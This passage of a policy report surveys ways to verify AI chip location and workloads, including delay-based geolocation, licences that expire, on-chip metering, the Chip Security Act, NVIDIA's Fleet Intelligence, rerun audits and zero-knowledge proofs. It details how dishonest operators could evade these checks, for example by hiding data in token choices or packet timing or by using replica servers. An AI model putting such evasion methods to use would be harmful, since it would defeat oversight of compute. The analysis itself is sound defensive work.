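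Several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes statistical methods that estimate the chip's most likely position from a set of delays. These methods help when the owner cooperates, but a dishonest owner can shift the estimate by adding a different delay for each landmark, so only the circles are reliable against an adversary.

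### Ways to cheat the clock

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an owner could use dark fibre (otherwise unused optical cable) to shorten delays and make a chip seem closer than it is. This can work if the verifier bases its calculation on ordinary internet traffic, which takes detours and waits in queues. A verifier that assumes a typical speed of 100 km per millisecond will take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip is within 500 km, when a straight private cable would let it be 1,000 km away. Even 1,000 km isn't a strict limit, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. To allow for a chain of microwave towers, the verifier has to accept a radius of 1,500 km for the same round trip.

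The owner could also take over a landmark and falsify its clock. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of landmarks near the countries most likely to divert chips, and a register that lists the declared site of each chip.

Timing alone locates only the device that sent the answer. A cheap computer beside the landmark could answer for a chip in another country, unless the answer must be signed with a key that never leaves the chip. A stolen key would therefore defeat the location check, just as it defeats attestation. If the manufacturer stores the key in a separate security module on the server's board, the test locates only the module, and the owner could leave the module in Malaysia and ship the GPU to China.

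The easiest way to cheat is not to answer. Chips in a shipping crate can't respond, and neither can chips the owner has disconnected from outside networks, so diversion before installation leaves no timing evidence. Missing responses are still informative if they are rare. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year to faults, so 500 chips that stopped answering in the same month would need an explanation.

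As one way to follow up, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If an owner has diverted 5% of its chips, 60 requests have about a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip. If it has diverted 1%, BIS would need about 300 requests for the same chance. This requires no new hardware, but embassy staff would have to learn to recognise a relabelled chip.

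Human inspectors can be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a law firm. Asking each machine to sign a single challenge would have exposed the replicas, because they have no keys. Inspectors who ask for the signature while standing next to the machine also don't need to trust network timing to confirm its location.

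### What exists for location

Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have already built a rudimentary timing check for the H100. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a landmark network $2.5–12.5 million a year, which is trivial for a company of NVIDIA's size. They judge the method highly effective against ordinary smuggling, but no published test has tried it against an owner who has private cables and has taken control of a landmark.

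They expect that manufacturers could add the function to chips already in use through a firmware update. The owner would have to install the update and keep it. The chip also needs rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an older, validly signed version that lacks the function. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the H100 appears to have such protection, but says it is probably not secure enough and new chips could be needed. Updating installed chips therefore seems good enough for owners who mean to comply and against thieves who lack technical skill.

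### Licences that run out

A location report leaves the chip running wherever it is. Offline licensing would go further, by making the chip depend on regular permission:

1. The chip generates a random number and gives it to the owner along with its identity.
2. The owner passes both to a licensing authority. This can happen over any channel, including a memory stick that somebody carries into a sealed building, which is why the scheme counts as offline.
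3. The authority decides whether the owner is in good standing. If so, it signs a licence that contains the random number and an allowance of use.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer fixed inside it, and adds the allowance to its balance. An old licence contains the wrong random number, so the owner cannot use it twice.
5. The balance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops or drops to a low speed.

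The chips in the earlier example perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so an allowance of 10²¹ operations would last each chip about 29 days. All 3,000 chips together would get 3 × 10²⁴ operations from one round of licences, so a run of 10²⁵ would need four rounds. The developer would have to renew the licences three times before finishing, and the authority could refuse each time. The authority would still need other evidence about what the chips were doing, because the operation count does not distinguish a language model from a weather forecast.

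A smuggled chip would work until its licensed allowance ran out. A small allowance limits this use but makes honest owners more dependent on the licensing service. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a chip that determines its own location and restricts itself where export controls apply. An authority could use licensing to similar effect by refusing a licence to any chip that fails the timing test.

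*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND report, considered offline licensing and another restriction, called a fixed set. A chip in a fixed set can exchange data at high speed only with a small group of other chips chosen in advance. Its owner could run modest jobs but could not join thousands of chips into a cluster for training a large model. A fixed set needs no renewals, so it avoids much of the trouble with licensing authorities discussed below.

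### Three ways to meter a chip

An allowance is only as good as the meter that subtracts from it. Ansari separates three designs.

The first, by the researcher James Petrie, scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks licences for itself, keeps its own balance, and can shut off a piece of circuitry that the chip needs for its work, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, which agrees with the published claim of less than 1%. This leaves out the wiring between each block and the circuit it controls, but even doubling the figure would only bring it to 1%. Silicon area is therefore a weak objection to the design. Physical protection is a bigger problem, since the blocks are tiny and exposed all over the chip.

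Petrie and colleagues later proposed the second design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). A separate "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. Because it has access to the content of the work, it could do far more than count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a strong FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, since the chip would enforce the rules wherever it was. A single enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who gets through it defeats all of its protections. Monitoring could also slow the chip. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs, and according to Ansari nobody has published how much performance it would lose if all its traffic had to pass through the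 guarantee processor.

The third design uses counters already on the chip. Ansari cites the RAND report, which says the H100 has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic over its links. With additional logic, a licence could limit their values. Ansari considers this the cheapest option and the weakest against an adversary, because the counters exist for debugging and are accessible through the firmware. He suggests it for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and an enclosed guarantee processor where the stakes are higher.

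| Mechanism | What works today | What remains on paper | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by delay | Rudimentary prototype on the H100 | Resistance to a determined owner | Firmware update, with doubtful protection against its removal |
| Many security blocks | A circuit design with a transistor estimate | A manufactured chip, and tests against physical attack | No, because the blocks are part of the silicon |
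| FlexHEG | Open designs for security chips that could serve as the guarantee processor | The complete device, its enclosure and its effect on speed | Not through software. Owners would have to give up their boards for refitting, if refitting is possible at all |
| Existing counters | The counters themselves | Protection from the owner, and limits tied to a licence | Firmware could probably report the counts, but secure limits would need new logic |

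In an April 2026 review, Ansari rates on-chip metering low on readiness, partly because an earlier assessment found no working prototypes. A regulator cannot order any of the three today, and they would need years of development.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill, as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The bill text published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure.

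In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, states that this version does not require companies to fit location tracking or remote shutdown. It lets existing security practices count as compliance and allows the Commerce Secretary to waive some rules. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House China committee nonetheless described the bill as a mandate for location verification. A June version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms and a report to Congress.

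Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the text under discussion in November accepted site inspections, sworn statements by companies, or signals from the chip. The article also cites a September finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, that signals from the chip were the cheapest option. MIT Technology Review, whose reporting the article draws on, also considered them the hardest to evade.

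On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed. Eastland describes the current wording as a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Congress still had to pass the defence bill before the act could become law, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The "or" matters because, if the Commerce Department accepts stock lists and staff statements, inspectors will be left with the kind of evidence that replica servers can defeat.

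The defence bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as capable as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Other rules deal with customers who rent chips instead of buying them. Location checks do little to enforce these rules, because the rules depend on who the customer is. A Chinese company can train a model on lawfully located GPUs in Malaysia that pass every location check. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. An operator may also need a licence if it starts serving such a company with chips it already has. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department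 broader powers over rented computing, passed the House in January but had not passed the Senate by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*.

### NVIDIA's change of position

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the act's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gives his version of their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". This is only Foster's side of a private conversation. He says NVIDIA put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for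 comment.

NVIDIA's later conduct is better evidence. In December 2025 it presented Fleet Intelligence, a service that shows customers the state of their GPUs across different sites. According to NVIDIA, the customer installs a small open-source program on each server, which reads data about the hardware without changing anything and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud. The program can also run the attestation procedure once a day or on request. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the company had developed a way to estimate location from this data and from network delays.

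The service was voluntary at first. In November 2026, NVIDIA reportedly made it a condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies will use it to show the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. NVIDIA can hardly argue that this mild kind of tracking is infeasible while requiring it of customers.

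Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch's count, which includes other companies' products. Its attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, so it could not verify the identity of many of the chips that smugglers have already moved. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the announcement contained neither a timetable nor a method for checking location during audits. Stopping a dishonest owner depends most on the method. The monitoring program runs on the owner's server, and the signed part of its report covers the chip's firmware. Unless NVIDIA also ties the timing measurement to a signature from the GPU, an owner could alter the program to report any location.

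NVIDIA has also argued that smuggling is a minor problem. In a statement quoted by Infobae, the company called the known diversion insignificant and "a drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already has. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told shareholders in June 2026 that data centres built from smuggled chips are a dead end because they need continuing support (The Next Web, 2026). But American prosecutors allege a single scheme worth billions of dollars. Huang's argument also depends on NVIDIA being able to tell which customers to refuse support, and for that it needs to know where its chips are.

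### The backdoor dispute

NVIDIA objects in principle to such functions because it considers them backdoors. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch built into a chip is a permanent flaw outside the user's control, and that hackers and hostile states would look for it. He rejected the comparison with phones that their owners can locate or wipe remotely, because the owner chooses those functions and can turn them off. He cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s as a precedent. It was an American encryption device with built-in access for the government. Researchers found flaws in it, the public distrusted it, and it failed in the market.

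The post came days after China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. The Chip Security Act was then only a proposal, and no public evidence showed a hidden function in the H20, so discussion of tracking alone was enough to damage a large customer's trust in the company. Buyers in the Gulf or India may also come to distrust its chips, and rivals such as Huawei will be glad to encourage that distrust.

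The act's sponsors expect the opposite effect on trade. They argue in the bill that chips which help reveal smuggling would allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to more partner countries. This is plausible where the government now refuses or delays sales because it can't tell where chips end up. Buyers in China would gain little, because the controls are meant to exclude them anyway.

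The backdoor objection to location reports seems weak. A backdoor normally means secret access, whereas this function would be public and outsiders could inspect its code. The reports themselves could at worst show an attacker where the chips are, which is a real concern for a military site but wouldn't stop the chips from working. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence unable to switch off or alter a GPU to avoid fears of a kill switch. The Chip Security Act as it stood in November would not disable diverted chips either.

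Licensing is different, because a chip stops when its licence expires, even if nobody attacks the chip. Somebody who destroyed the licensing authority's signing key, or kept its service offline for long enough, could halt every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals and power companies. A thief who stole the key could instead license smuggled chips indefinitely. The government that controls the authority could also halt an ally's chips by refusing renewals during a trade dispute. Foreign buyers have good reason to fear this, since even perfect cryptography would not prevent it.

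Designers can reduce the danger of an accident or an attack. If 30-day licences expire evenly through the month, a three-day failure stops about a tenth of the chips. If owners also renew ten days early, it stops none. Chips could slow down instead of halting, or accept a licence from any of several authorities in different countries, but each additional authority is another that a smuggler can bribe or rob. Petrie's security blocks store their public keys in memory that nobody can rewrite. This prevents owners from substituting their own keys, but it also prevents the authority from replacing a stolen key unless the manufacturer included spares.

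Licensing would make owners more dependent on an outside party than they are now. Its defenders can point out that buyers already depend on NVIDIA, since its GPUs accept only firmware that the company has signed, and a malicious update could disable them today. But an owner who distrusts an update can decline it and keep the old version, while an owner under a licence needs the authority's active consent every month. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect. NVIDIA's objection would apply much more strongly to that bill than to location checks.

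## Checking a declared workload by running part of it again

A verifier can check what a licensed and lawfully located chip computed by rerunning a declared piece of work and seeing whether the result matches. A developer that claims sixty days of weather simulation would have to produce code and inputs that reproduce the data its cluster sent out.

Two designs from 2026 describe the procedure in most detail. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sketches a complete system for two rival states. Its author, Cankaya, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, and presents the paper as a draft for experts to correct. The other is the Secure Gateway Device, the network tap by Cankaya and colleagues that hashes all traffic in and out of a data centre.

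### From the cable to the verdict

In the MIRI design, one request to a language model would go through these steps:

1. The prover places its AI servers inside a closed perimeter, so that data can enter and leave only through monitored cables. For inference, a perimeter can be as small as a few hundred chips.
2. A network tap copies everything that passes, hashes it in groups of packets and sends only the hashes out of the building. The tap has no information about whether a group belongs to a chatbot's answer or a software update.
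3. The prover gets the same hashes through a split fibre, checks them against its own copy of the traffic and stores that traffic. It also writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover has to bring the data behind them into a sealed auditing room in its own building, together with the model's weights and settings.
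5. Computers in the room hash the data, compare the result with the tap's hashes, run the request through the declared model and compare the outputs.
6. The room reports a pass or a fail. After a fail it can also point to the hashes of the suspicious records, but their content stays inside.

The tap hashes the real traffic independently, so a prover that invents a workload also has to make it reproduce that traffic.

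A prover that can't supply data matching a hash has failed outright. A rerun that produces a different output is harder to interpret, since the cause could be a false manifest, a software bug or a flipped bit in memory. Cankaya leaves the response to negotiators, but warns that an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation, and that deterrence weakens if cheaters can blame anomalies on malfunctions.

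A matching rerun confirms that the declaration is accurate (claim 1A). The same computers can then check whether the work was allowed (claim 1B). Comparing a model with an approved list is easy, but deciding whether somebody used it for a banned purpose takes judgement. Cankaya suggests giving that job to an AI inspector inside the room, and points to a protocol that limits such an inspector's answers to true, false, unsure or error.

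### Inside the Secure Gateway Device

An ordinary tap hashes the content of network traffic, so it would miss information that a prover hides in other details. For instance, the prover could encode a message in the port numbers its computers choose when they open connections, or in the gaps between packets.

The Secure Gateway Device therefore rewrites the traffic as well as copying it. It replaces the free choices with random numbers and holds packets briefly before sending them on a fixed schedule. If either side controlled the random numbers, it could hide messages in them, so each side's machine commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two.

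The verifier could also try to guess the text behind the hashes. A model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the verifier could easily identify a token hashed on its own by hashing every token and comparing the results. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover meaningful stretches of fewer than seven tokens within a month, and recommend hashing longer stretches.

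Storing the traffic looks affordable. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate at most 1,260 petabytes a year, or about €22.5 million of disk drives. This excludes the cost of the servers that would hold the drives, but it also assumes a very wasteful data format, which raises the estimate.

The device exists only as a schematic. Its designers' Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, while their example cluster would send out about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Many devices could share that load, and other engineers have built traffic-rewriting equipment that handles 100 gigabits a second. The designers expect a small engineering team to need a few months to build a demonstration model. Testing it against skilled attackers would follow.

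### How many records to rerun

The number of reruns needed follows from the earlier formula for random checks. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, each check misses the false records with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* independent checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a 95% chance of finding one, *k* has to be about 3 divided by *p*. If 1% of the records are false, the verifier needs about 300 checks. If 0.1% are false, it needs about 3,000, and 300 checks would find a false record only 26% of the time.

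The formula makes several assumptions, and a cheat will look for the one that fails:

- The prover can't predict the picks, so the verifier's choice must be truly random and come after the commitment.
- Every rerun of a false record exposes it. If a rerun recognises only half of them, the verifier needs twice as many checks.
- The records are of similar importance. A prover that packs one large forbidden job into a single record among a million has falsified only a millionth of them. The verifier should then pick records in proportion to the computing they represent.
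- The records are complete. Work that never entered the manifest or crossed the tap is not in the pool, and no amount of sampling will find it.

The calculation also covers only one audit. A prover that cheats continuously has to pass every audit, so its chance of being caught grows with each one. In a demonstration in *Fides* (2026), an open-source software testbed for such audits, a simulated device hides a training step in work that it declares as inference. One audit has about a 46% chance of catching it, and ten audits together have a more than 99.7% chance. Cankaya relies on this deterrence and assumes that a prover will break the rules only if it expects to stay hidden. Such deterrence does little against a state that needs to cheat only once and is ready to leave the agreement afterwards.

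### Why honest reruns differ

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and the split depends on the chip type, the software version and the number of requests the GPU handles together (the batch size).

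The differences are usually small, but their size depends heavily on the number format. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them for embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Changing the batch size shifted the results by about 10⁻⁷ in a 32-bit format and 10⁻⁴ in a 16-bit format on a GPU. In one compressed 8-bit format, the other requests in the batch could shift a result by up to 0.03.

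An auditor can accept any result close enough to the original. To set the tolerance, the auditor runs many honest jobs on the machines and batch sizes that the prover is allowed to use, and picks the narrowest limit that nearly all of them meet. The auditor has to repeat this for each number format, because a limit wide enough for the 8-bit case above would be 300,000 times too wide for the 32-bit one.

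When rerunning a language model, the auditor usually compares tokens. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the prover records the seed (the starting value of the random-number generator), the auditor can repeat the draw. If the prover declared the workload honestly, the rerun produces a different token only where two candidates were nearly tied, and the auditor accepts either.

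A cheat can use those near-ties by choosing the token that encodes its message. Cankaya and colleagues cite an experiment by Rinberg and colleagues (2025) on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights. Rerunning with a known seed left a cheat less than 0.5% of the information that a token could in theory carry, or about 0.1 bits per token, with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs can produce 400 million tokens a second, so Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cheat in control of every output could smuggle out 40 megabits a second. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take less than three days.

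If the false alarm rate of one in 10,000 applies to each token, an honest answer of 600 tokens has about a 6% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, and a sample of 3,000 such answers would include roughly 175 that do. A single alarm therefore means very little, and the auditor would have to look for more alarms than this rate predicts.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes that reruns should cut hidden capacity below 0.01%, to stop a developer from smuggling out material for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own graded attempts. That target is around fifty times lower than the limit in the Qwen experiment, assuming both figures use the same scale. The author knew of no prototype that reached it.

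### Matching every bit

The alternative is to remove the differences altogether. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the apparent randomness comes from missing records. He ran models on ordinary inference software and got identical results, down to the last bit, when he kept five things fixed:

- the type of GPU
- the weights, in the number format actually used
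- the way the software divides the model among GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one whole number per step. Separate GPUs of the same type gave identical results, except with some models whose weights were compressed to integers. The software for those models let processors add their results in whatever order they finished. Other software for the same compression format avoided the problem.

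The auditor doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU. He tested it on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. In one test, he compared 71 million intermediate values from the model's attention component, which relates the tokens of a text to each other, and found no differences.

If a prover adds an undeclared request to a batch, the batch size changes, and the resulting rounding differences often change the last digits of every other answer in the batch. These changes can reveal the extra request. But when the GPU read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size stopped affecting the results, so the method can miss undeclared requests at that stage. Cankaya quotes an average prompt length of about 5,400 tokens for late 2025, so this is the normal case. Batch size has more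 effect while the GPU writes the answer, so an undeclared request that needs an answer could still be detected then.

The computing requirements look manageable. Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 average requests a day on a large model would take about three server processors for the raw arithmetic alone, while a much heavier programme would take 275. Imitating a GPU's rounding multiplies these figures by at least ten, so the realistic range is about 30 to 2,750 processors. An auditor who uses the same type of GPU avoids that overhead.

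Developers could also choose arithmetic that always gives the same answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports that its software for the V4 model gives the same results at any batch size with little loss of speed. An earlier attempt by Thinking Machines Lab lost about 20%. Making results independent of batch size simplifies reruns but also removes the trace that a hidden request leaves in a batch. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces rounded numbers with integers and gets identical results on CPUs and GPUs. Its speed tests compare the method only with its own slow reference version, so how much it would slow a commercial service is unknown.

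Tests on real racks have begun. The hardware engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with tolerance-based reruns on a rack of NVIDIA H200s, according to its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes. The post gives no error rates for either. In Amodo's own grading of 17 pieces of engineering that the approach needs, reported in *Fides*, only four are active. Securing the computers that do the reruns is among those "not on track".

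### A computer that two rivals trust

Shavit's 2023 proposal depends on a neutral cluster for the reruns, and Cankaya thinks rival states can't build one that both would trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to make electronics that both sides could accept, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. A factory can sabotage a chip without adding any parts, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and even an electron microscope will rarely reveal the change.

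His answer is to use at least three small clusters from different suppliers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All of them receive the same data through split fibres and run the same check, and a result leaves the room only if their outputs match. The verifier's cluster can read the prover's secrets but can't send them anywhere, because the prover sees every outgoing message and knows what it should contain. The prover's equipment also converts each message from light to electricity and back, to remove any signals hidden in the light itself.

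The reruns need fast GPUs, which are far too complex for anyone to vet. Cankaya uses a small, simple computer to control the GPUs. It gives the GPU the inputs of the declared work but not the claimed output, then compares that output with the GPU's result. A corrupted GPU can then produce a match only by doing the calculation correctly.

Requiring both machines to agree means that if the verifier's machine finds a violation, the prover's machine can block the verdict by disagreeing. The disagreement triggers an investigation, so the cheating doesn't go unnoticed, but a finding of guilt has become a technical dispute. The verifier can abuse disagreement too, because each deliberate fault passes one bit of information to the outside. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

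*Refereed delegation* could help to settle such disputes. In *Verde* (2025), a system for customers who rent computing from strangers, several machines do the same job. If their answers differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and repeats only that one. The referee can have little computing power, because one operation is a tiny part of the job. The method works only if honest machines get exactly the same results, so *Verde* fixes the order of additions. In the auditing room, the referee would still have to see the inputs of the disputed operation.

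Arms control offers some encouragement, because engineers have built machines that analyse radiation from a nuclear warhead and show inspectors only whether it passes. But those machines perform one fixed measurement, while the auditing room has to run very large models and accept new software as the rules change. The room is also still only a design. Cankaya's plan assumes guards or cameras around the data centre at all times, inspectors who open equipment at random, and sensors for radio and sound. It doesn't yet specify how to install or power the clusters securely.

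### Why training is harder

Rerunning training goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), in which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a method for settling disputes over who owns a model. The owner saves checkpoints during training. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and checks whether they lead to the next one. For a single step, the difference between the original and the rerun was close to zero, but the uncertainty grew in proportion to the number of steps. To save computation, the verifier reruns only the parts of training where the weights changed most, since honest training tends to change them gradually.

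Shavit adapted this for governments in 2023. In his scheme, firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer keeps records of its training runs. An inspector collects snapshots from a sample of chips, and the developer has to show which run produced each one. The scheme also tracks chip sales so that nobody can assemble a large cluster outside it.

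The sampling formula works much less well here, because it needs many small records. A request of 6,000 tokens to a model that uses 100 billion weights takes one of the chips in the earlier example about three seconds. Now assume that the run of 10²⁵ operations consists of 200,000 steps and that the developer saves a checkpoint after every 1,000. The verifier can choose among only 200 stretches, each of which is 0.5% of the whole run. To have a 95% chance of finding a false one, it needs to rerun:

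- 155 stretches if two of the 200 are false, which is more than three-quarters of the training
- 27 stretches if twenty are false, which would occupy all 3,000 chips for 13 days

More frequent checkpoints reduce the verifier's work. If the developer saved one after every step, rerunning 300 single steps would take the verifier 0.15% of the original computation. But a checkpoint for a model of this size might take five terabytes, and 200,000 of them would fill about €18 million worth of disk drives at the price Cankaya and colleagues assume. The developer would also have to write five terabytes every 42 seconds. As a compromise, the developer can hash the state after every step but save only some of the states. When the verifier asks about a step, the developer recreates the state just before it from the nearest checkpoint and uses the hash to prove that it is correct. This moves most of the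 computation to the developer, and it works only if training is exactly repeatable.

Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference. Cankaya notes that common training software lets processors add their results in whatever order they finish, especially in the pass that calculates how to change the weights. Fixed-order alternatives exist, and he says leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. Researchers have repeated whole training runs exactly across three older types of NVIDIA GPU, but their largest language model had 117 million weights.

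Training is also harder to monitor with network taps, because thousands of chips constantly exchange their results and the monitored perimeter may have to enclose the whole cluster. A tap at the cluster's edge would record the data going in and the finished model coming out, but very little in between. Taps could instead go on the links among the chips, but Cankaya expects that they could only sample this traffic. Engineers are still testing whether they can split the light on such fast links without disturbing them.

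A verifier can avoid some reruns by examining the checkpoints. Models tend to memorise recent training data briefly, so if a developer claims to have used a particular batch of text just before a checkpoint, the model saved at that checkpoint should predict the text unusually well. The test can expose a false claim to have used some data, but it is weaker evidence that the developer used nothing else.

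### Proofs that need no rerun

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for an auditing room. Along with the output, the developer's computer produces a mathematical proof that a committed model turned a given input into that output. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and it reveals nothing further about the weights. The verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's machines or bring its own.

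Producing the proof is very slow. Cankaya takes his figures from zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove one pass of a Llama model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. The same GPU could run that pass in about a third of a second at half its peak speed, so the proof took roughly 2,400 times as long as the pass itself.

Sampling makes even this usable for inference. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya would set aside 100 to prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof succeeds, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests were false. He expects each proof to take only ten times as long for a model a hundred times larger, because zkLLM's proving time grew with the square root of the model's size. Both estimates are optimistic, because an average request is about three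 times as long as the text in zkLLM's test, and the square-root trend comes from models with 13 billion weights or fewer.

Rounding is a problem here too, because these proofs work with whole numbers, so zkLLM proves a slightly different calculation from the one on the GPU. The effect on quality is tiny. For the 13-billion-weight model, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 6.520 to 6.528. But the tokens may not match what the tap recorded, so the verifier must again accept close results. Nobody has yet combined a proof with an exact imitation of a GPU's rounding for a whole model. Standard systems also disclose the model's architecture, which a developer may consider a trade secret.

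| Method | Tested on | Cost of one check | Room left for a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with a tolerance | Qwen3-30B-A3B | About the same as the original work | About 0.1 bits per token |
| Exact rerun | Qwen3-4B, imitating four GPU types | At least ten times the arithmetic on ordinary processors, or about the original cost on the same type of GPU | Undeclared requests in batches with long prompts |
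| Zero-knowledge proof | Llama with 13 billion weights | About 2,400 times the original work | Differences between whole-number and GPU arithmetic |

Proofs of training are much further off. At zkLLM's proving time per operation, an A100 would need about 24 years to prove just one of the 200,000 steps in the example, although larger models may take less time per operation. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang outline a way to do better, and note that earlier systems only handle models of up to about 13 billion weights. For now, a regulator checking a large training run has to rely on checkpoints and partial reruns, done in a place the developer will accept.

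## Detecting computation that was not declared

Reruns and proofs cannot reveal work that a developer left out of its declaration. That work may have run in a data centre that the verifier knows about (claim 2A) or in one that nobody declared (claim 2B). The verifier can count chips and attach instruments in a known data centre, but it has to search a whole country to find an unknown one.

### Adding up the chips

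Compute accounting compares what a cluster could have done with what its operator says it did:

undeclared work = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation − declared work

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful operations. Inspectors can count chips and use electricity meters to tell how long the servers were running, but utilisation is much harder to establish. Baker and colleagues put it at from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. Training commonly reaches about 50%.

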